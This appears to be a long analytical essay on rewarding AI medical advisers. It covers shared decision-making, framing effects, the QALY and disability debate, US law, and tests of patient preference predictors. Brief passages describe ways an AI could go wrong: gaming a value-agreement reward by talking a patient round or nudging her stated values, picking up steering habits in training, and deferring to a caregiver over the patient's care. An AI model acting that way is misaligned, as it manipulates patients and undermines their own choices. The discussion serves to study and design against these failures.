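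People who disagree about a treatment may still agree on how an adviser should behave. In the earlier example of 100 raters, if the developer's instructions lead them to reward the treatment they would choose themselves, they split 60 to 40 and the model learns to favour A. If the developer instead asks which answer is better advice for someone who hasn't decided, many raters from both camps might prefer an answer that describes A and B fairly.

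They may not agree completely, though. The four doctors with the breast cancer patient disagreed about that, and a deliberative doctor would consider an agnostic assistant a poor one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the standards are open to dispute and want everyone with a stake in them to negotiate them. Courts and professional bodies have already written down much of what they expect of a doctor, so negotiations over medical advice at least have a starting point.

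### Patients who want a recommendation

Some patients don't want to choose. About a fifth of the men in the Dutch radiotherapy study declined to choose their own dose. Elwyn and colleagues acknowledge that offering options can unsettle people, and that patients may feel abandoned if the clinician hands over the whole decision. An AI penalized in training for every recommendation would learn to hand over the whole decision even to patients who don't want to make it.

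Shared decision-making doesn't require this. The professional guidance that the UK Supreme Court relied on lets a doctor recommend the option she thinks best, as long as she doesn't pressure the patient to accept it. The court went further and held that a doctor who considers one treatment medically preferable should explain why. It also accepted that a patient may decline to discuss the risks.

A developer could therefore reward a recommendation when the patient asks for one, as long as the AI ties it to something she has said. The AI might tell her that B seems to fit better because she dreads spending her days in bed, and that A would be the better choice if she could put up with that for the extra time. It would lose points if it kept pressing after she disagreed. If a patient says "you decide" and won't discuss her values at all, any recommendation has to rest on someone else's values,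 and a process reward doesn't determine whose values the AI should use.

### Order and framing

An adviser can follow every step and still steer the patient. "A gives you another year and a half" and "A means four years of constant side effects" are both true, but a patient who hears only the first may choose differently from one who hears only the second. The order of the options may also affect the choice. A paternalistic doctor who selects facts to win the patient's consent does this on purpose, but an AI could pick up the habit in training without anyone intending it.

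Di Palma and colleagues recommend comparing options symmetrically, using the same outcomes over the same period. For both A and B, the AI would give the length of life first, then the state of health. A grader can check this in a single transcript.

Steering by the order of options shows up only across many conversations. The developer could have the AI describe option A first to a randomly chosen half of its patients and option B first to the rest. If 55% choose A when they hear about it first and 45% when they hear about it second, the order changes the choice of about one patient in ten. Randomizing stops the AI from pushing everyone the same way, but it can't give any one patient a neutral order, because one option has to come first. She is still better off than with an adviser whose leaning nobody has measured.

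### Agreement between values and choice

Whether a patient's choice agrees with her values seems to be the most important measure, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with judging only the process. To apply it, a researcher needs a rule for which treatment those values support. If the patient rates survival highest and then picks B, her choice counts as a mismatch under the rule, but she may have meant that she wants to live longer only if she can still look after herself. The rule is a simple version of the weighted sum that value-flexible systems use, and it has the same difficulty with exceptions and limits.

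A developer who rewarded this agreement would be scoring the choice after all. The AI could raise its score by talking her into the treatment that matched her questionnaire answers, or by nudging those answers toward the treatment she already favoured.

Leaving the measure out also has a drawback. An AI could receive full marks for going through every step with a woman who says she wants above all to be at her grandson's graduation in three years, even if she chooses B because she has misremembered which treatment lasts longer.

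Supporters of shared decision-making can answer that a mismatch should lead to another question rather than a lower score. The AI would point out that B is expected to give her two and a half years and ask how that fits with the graduation. It would earn the same reward whether she switched to A or explained that she would rather have two good years with her grandson than be too ill to leave the house on graduation day.

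## Whose valuation of a health state should count?

A patient choosing between two treatments has usually never lived with their side effects, so someone has to judge how bad those would be. That could be the patient, the public, or people who have the same side effects now. People who live with a condition often rate their quality of life higher than outsiders do when they imagine having it, so an AI's advice can depend on whom its developer asked.

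Suppose the public gives life with A's side effects a weight of 0.5, while patients who have had them for years give it 0.7. A then yields 2.0 QALYs by the public's weight and 2.8 by the patients', compared with 2.25 for B. An AI trained on the public's answers would therefore recommend B, and one trained on the patients' answers would recommend A.

The question of whose valuation should count remains even without QALYs, because an adviser scored on its process still has to describe life on A. A description based on what healthy people imagine would leave a different impression from one based on what patients on A report.

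### How large the gap is

*The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999) is the best-known paper on the gap. It is based on interviews with 153 people with disabilities, who described a good life as depending on a balance between body, mind and spirit and on good relationships with other people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% called their quality of life good or excellent. But almost half of that group did not, so the study does not justify telling a newly disabled patient that she will be fine. It also does not show how far outsiders would have misjudged these people's lives.

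*Whose quality of life?* (Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, 2003) cites time trade-off weights for long-term kidney dialysis of 0.39 from the public and 0.56 from dialysis patients. The patients valued life on dialysis more highly than the public did, but they would still have given up over four in ten of their remaining years to be free of it.

The gap between imagination and experience is even wider for day-to-day mood. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) had 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people report their mood on handheld computers at random moments for a week. The patients were in a good mood most of the time, about as often as the healthy people, who had expected life on dialysis to be much gloomier.

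The size of the gap between patients' and the public's valuations depends partly on the method. A meta-analysis by Dolders and colleagues (2006) found no significant difference. A later one by Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010) found that patients gave higher values than the public on rating scales and in time trade-offs, but not in standard gambles.

The public may underestimate how much mental illness reduces quality of life. In *Valuing Health*, Dolan and Metcalfe (2012) compared time trade-off answers with people's reports of their own well-being. Trouble walking affected well-being less than the trade-offs implied, and anxiety and depression affected it more. A developer therefore can't correct the public's weights by raising them all by the same amount, because that would make the advice worse for people with depression.

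Most QALY calculations still use the public's weights. *Disability and Health State Utility Values* objects that researchers would not accept a survey of a majority group as evidence about a minority's experience. Samples of the public include some disabled people, but nondisabled people outnumber them.

### Why patients and the public disagree

Healthy people may rate a health state lower than patients do because they forecast badly. Someone who imagines being paralysed tends to think about the accident and the activities she would lose, and may not consider that she would get used to it. *Disability and Sunshine* (Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, 2005) tested ways of correcting this. People expected a better life with paraplegia after thinking about how their feelings about past events had faded, but not after considering more areas of life. If bad forecasts explain the gap between the two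 groups' ratings, the adviser should believe the patients and tell newly ill people what those patients report.

Patients may also have adapted by learning new skills, rearranging their homes and finding other things to enjoy. If so, the public could be right about the first months and patients about later years. But adaptation is often incomplete. In *Does happiness adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) used British survey data that followed the same people over time, and estimated that those who became disabled recovered roughly 30% to 50% of the life satisfaction they had lost. Lucas (2007) used similar German and British data and found little recovery.

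The speed of adaptation matters a great deal to someone with only a few years to live. Suppose life on A has a weight of 0.4 until a patient adapts and 0.7 afterward. If she adapts after one year, A gives her 0.4 + 3 × 0.7 = 2.5 QALYs and is better than B. If she needs two years, A gives her 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.2 QALYs and is slightly worse than B. Long-term survivors' ratings would not show this difference, because they cover only life after adaptation. They also leave out patients who found A unbearable and stopped taking it.

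A third possibility is that patients have changed what they mean by a good score, as the walker did when he began comparing himself with others on his ward. This can't easily explain the dialysis figures, because people answer a time trade-off in years of life instead of giving a score. But where it explains the gap, the two groups' ratings are not comparable, and the adviser should report concrete facts, such as how many patients can climb stairs.

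The least comfortable explanation is that people in bad circumstances learn to expect little. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A disabled man who has heard for years that jobs and travel aren't for people like him may say he is content without them. If an AI takes his contentment at face value, it may never mention the rehabilitation that would let him work. But an outsider can dismiss any disabled person's happiness this way, and the person can't prove that it is real. The AI can check more fairly by telling the man what is available and seeing whether he wants it.

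Evidence from former patients complicates all of these explanations. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) studied people whose colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, had been surgically reversed. These former patients valued life with a colostomy about as low as the public did, and well below current patients. They had lived with one, so ignorance can't explain their low valuation. Either they remembered it as worse than it was, or current patients had come to accept something that people stop tolerating once they are free of it.

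### Pleasure, preference and objective goods

Even a complete explanation of the gap would leave a question about values, because people disagree about what makes a life go well. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) sorted the main answers into three theories in *Reasons and Persons*. The theories imply different judgments about a climber who loses the use of her legs and, five years later, coaches a junior team, enjoys her days and rates her life as highly as she did before the injury.

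On a hedonist view, well-being consists of pleasant experience. If the climber feels as good as she did before the accident, she is as well off, whether she found new pleasures or lowered her expectations. A developer who held this view would reward good moods, measured at random moments as in the dialysis study. The developer would also have to accept that a drug did her no harm if it left her cheerful and indifferent to everything.

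On a preference view, a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. The climber wants to coach, and she does. But she might also give up several years of life to walk again, as the dialysis patients would have done to be healthy, and in that case her disability still counts as a loss. Her wishes have also changed since the day of the accident, when she wanted above all to climb and might have accepted a very risky operation for the chance. Many defenders of the view count only preferences that would survive good information and reflection. This discounts preferences the man formed without ever hearing about rehabilitation, but it doesn't settle whether the climber's earlier or later wishes should decide.

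A third view holds that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If moving about freely is one of these goods, the climber has lost something even if she never misses it. This view does not necessarily support the public's valuations, because friendship and achievement usually count as goods too, and outsiders who picture only the wheelchair overlook them. Some philosophers also reject the assumption that disability is bad in itself. In *The Minority Body*, Elizabeth Barnes (2016) argues that a physical disability is a way of being different, though other people's treatment can make it worse. The definition of disability is also disputed. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* lists accounts that define it by what is normal for the species, by its effect on a person's own sense of welfare, or by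 limits on abilities people are entitled to.

An adviser doesn't have to pick one of these theories for everyone. One patient may care mainly about how she will feel on A, while another cares about whether she can still work, even if she would be cheerful without a job. The AI could tell both of them that people on A are usually in good spirits but that most have stopped working. These reports from people living with the side effects help each patient predict what her life on A would be like, and she can decide how much each part of it matters. If the AI relied on a single weight instead, whether from patients or the public, it would be making both judgments for her.

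### Double jeopardy

The choice of judge also raises a question of fairness. John Harris, a British philosopher, argued in *QALYfying the value of life* (1987) that QALYs expose disabled people to double jeopardy. They already have the misfortune of a disability, and a health service that maximizes QALYs then gives them lower priority for life-saving treatment because of it.

Suppose an operation costs £240,000 and gives ten more years of life to anyone who has it. A patient in full health gains 10 QALYs, at £24,000 each. A patient whose permanent disability has a weight of 0.6 gains 6 QALYs, at £40,000 each. If a health service judged the two groups separately against NICE's current range of £25,000–£35,000, it would pay for the first group and probably refuse the second, though patients in both groups would gain ten years and might want them equally.

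Singer, McKie and colleagues replied in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (1995). They imagined people choosing a rule for allocating scarce treatment without knowing whether they would be disabled. They argued that if most people would rather survive in good health than with a serious disability, it would be rational to give some priority to patients who will be in good health. Harris answered that a person who wants to go on living loses everything by dying, whatever others think of her quality of life.

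The QALY formula has no term for disability, so critics usually allege indirect discrimination. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* defines this as imposing on a group a disadvantage that is out of proportion to the benefit for others. A health service can reply that the same money benefits other patients, but an adviser to one patient usually can't make that argument.

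A QALY reward can still treat her differently. Suppose one treatment gives a patient four years with side effects that lower the weight by 0.2, and another gives three years without them. An EQ-5D value set would take the same 0.2 from everyone:

| Patient | Weight before side effects | Four years | Three years | QALYs favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | Longer life |
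| Disabled, public's weight | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | Shorter life |
| Disabled, her own weight | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 | Longer life |

The AI would advise the disabled patient to choose the shorter life and the other patient to choose the longer one, although the treatments would affect both in the same way. The recommendation changes when the starting weight falls below 0.8. Different advice could be justified if side effects are harder to bear on top of a disability, but the public's weights don't contain that information about her. When the AI uses her own weight, it gives both patients the same advice.

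### Repairs and what they give up

*How to avoid unfair discrimination against disabled patients in healthcare resource allocation* proposes surveying the population that a treatment is meant for, so that the ratings come from people who live with the condition. This helps patients when the treatment would keep them alive, but it can hurt them when the treatment would relieve the disability. Ten years of a complete cure are worth 4 QALYs if the public rates the condition at 0.6, but only 1 if patients rate it at 0.9. *Consideration of the limitations of cost-effectiveness analysis for severe-rare disease drugs* describes how patients' higher ratings make a disease look milder and its treatment less valuable.

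Another fix is the equal value of life years gained, which gives every added year of life the same weight, whatever the patient's health. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American group that assesses whether drugs are worth their price, publishes it alongside QALYs and uses a weight of about 0.85, the average for the US population. In the operation example, ten added years count as 8.5 for both patients. Health improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway count the same as in QALYs.

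But the measure ignores how good the added years are. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care (PIPC), which campaigns against QALYs, acknowledges that the measure gives less value to treatments that improve quality of life during extended years. This is a serious defect for the choice between A and B. If the patient would die within weeks without treatment, nearly all her years on either option are added years, so A scores 4 × 0.85 = 3.4 and B scores 2.5 × 0.85 = 2.1, however bad A's side effects are. An AI with this reward would always recommend A, as an AI rewarded for survival would, and it would overrule every patient who prefers B.

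*Measuring the Budget Impact of Nondiscriminatory Cost-Effectiveness* describes a different approach, called GRACE, that counts health gains for more when people have less health. It multiplies the amount a health system will pay by a factor that is 1 for perfectly healthy people and rises with existing disability. If a health system normally pays up to $150,000 per unit of gain, a factor of 1.5 would raise the limit to $225,000. The higher limit could secure coverage for a disabled patient, but it can't improve the advice she gets, because the factor is the same for both of her options and doesn't change their order. GRACE also replaces the usual weights with a curve, so that the same improvement can be worth more to a sicker person, and this change could affect the advice.

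Critics and defenders of QALYs disagree about whether any of this is enough. The National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, criticized QALYs in a 2019 report. ICER replied that cost-effectiveness analysis should never be used to discriminate, but that discarding measures of quality of life would reject patients' own experience. The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund's *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) argues that using QALYs breaks the law even when an assessor publishes the equal-value measure beside them.

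### A 2026 study of who gains QALYs

In September 2026, the health economists' society ISPOR announced in *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026) that a study had found "no evidence" that QALYs inherently disadvantage disabled people. The study, *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?* (Ma, Neumann and colleagues, 2026), had been published in April. It first worked through five scenarios in which a treatment changed survival or quality of life by different amounts for disabled and nondisabled patients. Which group gained more QALYs depended on the sizes of those changes, and neither group gained fewer in all five scenarios.

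A treatment that raises a disabled patient's quality-of-life weight from 0.4 to 0.7 adds 0.3 QALYs a year, while one that raises a healthier patient's from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.1. But if a treatment extends both patients' lives by five years at their original weights, the disabled patient gains 2 QALYs and the healthier one gains 4.

Ma and colleagues then looked for real examples in a registry of cost-effectiveness analyses, covering chronic diseases including rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. They matched 11 published analyses to their scenarios. In nine of them, the disabled subgroup gained more QALYs, had a lower cost per QALY, or had a treatment that was better and cheaper.

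This is good evidence against the claim that QALYs always work against disabled people, but it doesn't answer Harris's complaint, which concerns treatments that extend life without removing the disability. A count across 11 analyses can't show that patients who receive those treatments are treated fairly. The sample is also small, and people with arthritis or diabetes may have more to gain from treatment than people with a lifelong, irreversible condition. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scenarios and diseases they examined.

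The result is less favourable for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that progressively weakens the muscles. *The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* compares two hypothetical drugs, one that delays death and one that only delays earlier stages of decline. The drug that delayed death came out as less valuable, even when patients spent the extra years in the best health available to them. Three of its authors work for Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells Duchenne drugs. Part of the effect comes from the cost of caring for patients who live longer. An adviser rewarded for QALYs alone would not count that cost, but it would still give the extra years little weight.

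Disability advocates have long objected to the QALY. PIPC's *It Is Time to Let Go of the QALY's Legacy of Discrimination* argues that the measure in effect rates treatments by how closely they make a disabled person resemble a nondisabled one, so it favours people with some disabilities over others. Ma and colleagues' results are also compatible with this objection, since a patient whose disability can be reversed by treatment may gain many QALYs, while a patient whose disability is permanent gains few.

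### What American law covers

American law restricts QALYs more than British law does, but mainly when the government uses them. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 limits how the health secretary may use comparative research in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people. According to the Social Security Administration's *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research*, the secretary may not treat extending a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person's life as worth less than extending someone else's. The secretary also may not use a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what Medicare covers or pays for. The research institute that the act created may not use such a threshold to establish which care is cost-effective or recommended.

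Another clause addresses the choice between A and B almost directly. In deciding coverage, payment and incentives, Medicare may not use the research in a way that prevents patients, or is intended to discourage them, from choosing a treatment based on how they weigh a longer life against the risk of disability. The clause applies only to those Medicare decisions. The act does not regulate what a doctor or a chatbot tells a patient, and it expressly allows research and information on how likely a treatment is to cause disability.

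Congress added a related limit in the Inflation Reduction Act, which bars Medicare's administrators from using standard QALYs when they set maximum drug prices (Lakdawalla and Doctor, 2024, *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*). The House of Representatives later passed a wider ban covering federal agencies and private plans within Medicare and Medicaid, in what Managed Healthcare Executive's *House Passes QALY Ban Bill* describes as a party-line vote. In January 2026, former members of Congress from both parties were still calling for a ban (*Congress should ban metric that devalues people with disabilities*, QOSHE, 2026).

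The 2024 disability rule goes further into the consulting room. The Department of Health and Human Services issued it under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bars disability discrimination in federally funded programmes, so it binds hospitals and clinics that take the department's money. Two sections matter here:

| Section | What it prohibits | Individual advice |
|---|---|---|
| Value assessment (84.57) | Using a measure that discounts life extension because of disability to deny someone equal access to a service | Covered if the measure affects a referral or treatment |
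| Medical treatment (84.56) | Denying treatment because of bias or a belief that a disabled life is worth less | Covered if the adviser withholds a treatment or puts special pressure on a disabled patient |

HHS says the value-assessment section bans discriminatory uses of assessment methods but doesn't ban any particular method. A hospital can't avoid the rule by buying the tool from someone else, because the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations, covers measures used through contracts and licences.

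Both sections appear to have survived the order of 23 September 2026 in *Texas v. Kennedy*, in which a federal judge approved a settlement that struck out the rule's requirements to serve disabled people in the community where appropriate. *AAPD Statement on Ruling Vacating Community Integration Provisions in 2024 Section* (Hess, 2026) notes that the order applies in every state and closes the case. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) lists the provisions struck out, and neither section is among them. DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government’s Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026) confirms that the rest of the 2024 rule stands.

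A hospital's AI may therefore tell a disabled patient what each treatment is likely to do, since the rule allows hospitals to give information based on current medical knowledge. It may not use a judgment that her life is not worth living as a reason to steer her toward hospice. The department's explanation in the Federal Register gives the example of a hospital that repeatedly asks a disabled patient to agree to a do-not-resuscitate order but would not do this with anyone else. Patients can still refuse treatment for any reason, as long as nobody obtained the refusal through discrimination.

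The harder case is the disabled patient whom a QALY reward would steer toward a treatment that gives her three years of life instead of four. If the hospital uses the AI's ranking to decide whether to refer her for the four-year option, the value-assessment section of the 2024 rule seems to apply. The rule's wording is less clear if she hears about both treatments, gets a recommendation for the three-year option and is free to ignore it. Neither the rule nor the Affordable Care Act's limits would apply if she gets the same recommendation at home from a chatbot whose maker takes no federal health funding.

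## Can a patient's values be known well enough to be a target?

Using how much a patient herself values life with side effects avoids many objections to using the public's valuation, but it assumes that she already has a view. If she forms one only while talking to the adviser, an AI rewarded for matching her values also helps shape them.

### Values that exist and values that form

Some values exist before anyone asks about them. A Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions all his life will refuse them no matter who asks or how they word the question. But a woman who has never imagined four years of nausea may not have decided how much weight to give it until an interviewer asks for a number. She will think of things she already cares about, such as her garden and not being a burden on her son, and settle on 0.5 as she talks.

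Methods for learning patients' values usually assume that those values already exist. Zhong and Wang, who turn questionnaire answers into a weight, treat the preference as a latent variable, which can't be observed directly but influences every answer. On that assumption, each answer is an imperfect measurement of the same preference, and asking more questions improves the estimate. But if the patient is still forming her preference, asking more questions may change it.

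Researchers can test for this by describing the same choice to people in two ways. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, described two treatments for lung cancer to patients, doctors and business students. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the period around the operation and 34 are alive after five years. All 100 survive radiation treatment, but 22 are alive after five years. Participants chose radiation 18% of the time when the figures were given as survivors and 44% of the time when the same figures were given as deaths. The wording swayed doctors about as much as patients.

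A preselected option on a form can also influence what patients choose. In *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals for End-of-Life Care* (2013), Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues gave seriously ill patients an advance directive, a document that records a person's treatment wishes in case she later can't decide. When the form had comfort care already selected, 77% of patients kept that choice. When it had life extension selected, 43% switched to comfort care, and when it had nothing selected, 61% chose comfort care.

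In both studies, many people seem to have known what they wanted. The 43% who chose comfort care had to change the preselected answer, and 23% of the other group turned comfort care down although it was preselected. But the gap between 77% and 43% suggests that the preselected answer determined the choice for about a third of the patients.

An AI adviser could find out which patients are like that third by asking about A and B twice, once in years gained and once in years lost. If a patient answers the same way both times, the AI has a value to work with. If she doesn't, telling her so and helping her think would be more honest than averaging the two answers into a weight.

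### How long a stated preference lasts

Two systematic reviews seem to disagree about how stable end-of-life preferences are. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same over time in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

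Much of the disagreement may come from how many times researchers interviewed each patient. Murali and colleagues counted every patient who changed at least once, and used the highest figure when a study gave several. If each patient has a 10% chance of answering differently from one interview to the next, 10% will have changed after two interviews. After seven interviews, the most in any of the studies, 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% will have changed at least once, even though the chance of changing between interviews has stayed the same. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview.

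Some of those changes will be noise, because a patient misread the question or was tired that day, for example. The reviews can't separate noise from a real change of mind. An AI has the same difficulty when a patient says one thing in March and another in May.

Stability also depends on what the researchers asked about. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and had them rate the importance of six aims. For each of five aims, including being comfortable and staying independent, at least 80% kept the same view. For extending life, only 61% did. The share who called it important was 43% at the start, 32% at 12 weeks and 39% at 24 weeks, so comparing the group's first and last figures would have missed most of the individual changes. The choice between A and B depends on the importance of extending life, the aim on which these people's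 views were least stable.

Murali and colleagues also looked at why patients' preferences change. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move toward aggressive treatment. In another, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to put quality of life ahead of living longer. An adviser can correct a patient's misunderstanding of the prognosis and then ask again what the patient wants. It shouldn't dismiss a wish for comfort from a patient who feels hopeless, since that wish may be sincere and well founded, but it can ask again in a week if the decision can wait that long.

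None of this rules out using a patient's values as a target while she can still speak for herself. The AI would need to record when she gave each weight and check with her that it still holds before she makes a decision. Murali and colleagues similarly think doctors should prepare patients and families to make decisions when they arise rather than depend on old documents.

### Patients who can't be asked

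A patient's values are hardest to know when the patient can no longer say what they are. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when an important decision comes up. A surrogate, usually a relative, is then supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

Surrogates are often wrong about what patients would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates tried to guess the answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had picked them for the role or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

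Later papers sometimes report a higher error rate for surrogates than the 2006 review, which puts it at about a third. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) says that surrogates get the patient's preferences wrong in one-third to one-half of cases. The difference matters because any predictor has to beat surrogates' accuracy.

Relatives also tend to be overconfident. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 Swiss adults over 50 who lived as couples or had partners in the same survey. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share who identified those wishes correctly ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question.

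Another problem is that an AI advising a relative may never hear from the patient. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tests models with simulated caregivers, some of whom present an inferior treatment as closely tied to their own beliefs about responsible care. A system trained to respect the user's values could follow the caregiver's beliefs and be scored as successful.

### Predicting from a population or from one person

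A patient preference predictor is a model that estimates what an incapacitated patient would choose. The simplest kind relies on what people in general want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) builds one from a single rule. If a patient has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate after life-saving treatment, the model predicts that she wants the treatment. Otherwise, it predicts that she doesn't.

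The researchers compared this rule with surrogates on situations taken from the earlier studies. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%, even though the rule used no information about the individual patient. Shalowitz and colleagues think both scored well above 68% because these situations were easier. Many involved comas and resuscitation, which the public knows something about.

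A more detailed predictor would use the patient's age, religion, education and other characteristics. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed one in 2014, based on large surveys that would ask people about themselves and the treatments they would want. A hospital could use its predictions to inform a discussion or to set a default that the surrogate could overrule.

Critics objected that a patient's religion or age is not her reason for wanting anything. In response, Brian Earp and others proposed a personalised predictor, a language model trained further on her emails, posts, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. They describe it as a "digital psychological twin" that doctors and relatives could ask what she would choose.

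### What the tests found

Several groups have tested parts of this idea on very different choices. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three predicted these preferences better than the participants' partners did.

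In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 sample answers from a choice experiment, in which people pick between hypothetical treatments, and had it predict further choices. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. In a follow-up, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues explain that earlier results of about 70% came from data on people with similar preferences. It was still unclear whether the model could keep track of patients who want different things, as an AI adviser would have to.

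*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used people's choices about which of two strangers should receive a kidney, given facts such as the strangers' age, health and drinking habits. Showing a language model 20 of one person's choices did little or nothing to help it predict the rest. A simple statistical model fitted to the same 20 choices predicted them much better. The examples held enough information for a simpler method, so the language models may have failed because they didn't learn from them.

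Researchers at the National University of Singapore are developing another system, which takes a person through scenarios to learn how they rank longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports how often an early prototype agreed with participants, but not how many participants there were or how agreement was measured.

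| Test | Choice to predict | What the predictor used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates, 2006 review | Treatment in imagined situations | Personal knowledge of the patient | 68% |
| Shalowitz and colleagues | Life-saving treatment, mostly easier situations | One general rule | 78.5% |
| Starke and colleagues | Resuscitation | Survey data on the person | Up to 70.6% |
| Cheng | Hypothetical treatments | Sample choices, read by GPT-4 | About 70% |
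| Dickerson and colleagues | Which stranger gets a kidney | 20 of the person's choices, in a simple model | 82.4% |
| NUS Medicine | Medical scenarios | The person's responses to scenarios | 86.7% |

### Why the accuracies can't be ranked

Each of these figures depends heavily on how much people agree about the question, so they don't establish that the Singapore prototype is the best predictor and relatives are the worst. In Meier and colleagues' sample, 63.3% wanted resuscitation in their current health, while 94.6% would refuse life-prolonging treatment if they had no hope of recovery. A program that gave everyone the majority's answer would score those same percentages without using any information about the individuals.

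That comparison makes the Swiss predictor look less impressive. Its data came from the same national survey as Meier and colleagues', though from a larger group. If a similar share of that group wanted resuscitation, always guessing yes would have been right about 63% of the time, and the best model, at 70.6%, would have avoided roughly one in five of the errors made by guessing. This is an improvement, but a much smaller one than it would seem to someone who assumed that guessing is right half the time.

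The predictors also had different information, and predicting someone's next choice from 20 similar choices is easier than predicting it from her age and education. A patient's choices about strangers may not predict her choices about her own treatment, because she might choose the younger of two patients to receive a kidney without thinking that her own remaining years are worth less.

People's inconsistency also limits how accurately their answers can be predicted. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed people for two hours each and had language models use the transcripts to predict their survey answers. The models matched about 69% of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81% of their own. A score of 80% is therefore almost as high as a predictor can get on such questions,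 but it would leave a good deal of room for improvement on questions people always answer the same way.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, because both predictors are tested on the same people and questions. The general rule was as accurate as surrogates in the same situations, and the Swiss models predicted resuscitation preferences more accurately than partners did. These results make it hard to defend surrogates by claiming that they know best what the patient would choose. They are much weaker evidence that a machine can predict those choices well.

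Average accuracy also doesn't show who bears the errors. If a predictor always answers yes to resuscitation, every mistake falls on someone who didn't want it. Language models may also tend to give the majority's answer. In the kidney study, between 0.2% and 6% of the models' choices went against the majority, compared with about 17% of people's choices. The two possible mistakes also have different consequences, since doctors can later stop treatment that a patient didn't want, but they can't bring back someone they didn't resuscitate.

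Even a correct prediction of a patient's choice may reproduce a misunderstanding. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation* found that, among 1,469 people in the Swiss survey, those who overestimated how many patients survive resuscitation were more likely to want it. The Bottom Line's *Shared Decision Making in Resuscitation Decisions* puts survival after a cardiac arrest in hospital below 20%. A model trained on the survey would learn to predict that a man who thinks most patients survive wants resuscitation, though he might have refused it if he had known the figure.

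### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Beatrice Marchegiani, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) that better tests would not rescue the personalised predictor. She starts from the premise that a patient's emails and messages either contain evidence of what the patient would want or they don't.

Suppose that after her father's death a woman emailed her sister that she would never want to be kept alive on a ventilator. A model trained on her emails might well predict that she would refuse one. But her sister and doctors could read the email itself, and could also see from it when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was upset or joking. Training discards that context, and the email only slightly changes which words the model is likely to produce. According to Marchegiani, the model is then unnecessary, and worse than the evidence it learned from.

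If the woman wrote nothing relevant, the model will still answer, using patterns from its general training. Its answer is then a guess about people like her, but because it is written in her style, her family may mistake it for her own view. With a population-level predictor, they can at least see that the answer is based on statistics.

Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find passages in the patient's records relevant to the decision, sort them into those for and against the treatment, and show them word for word with their dates and sources. Relatives and doctors would decide what the passages mean.

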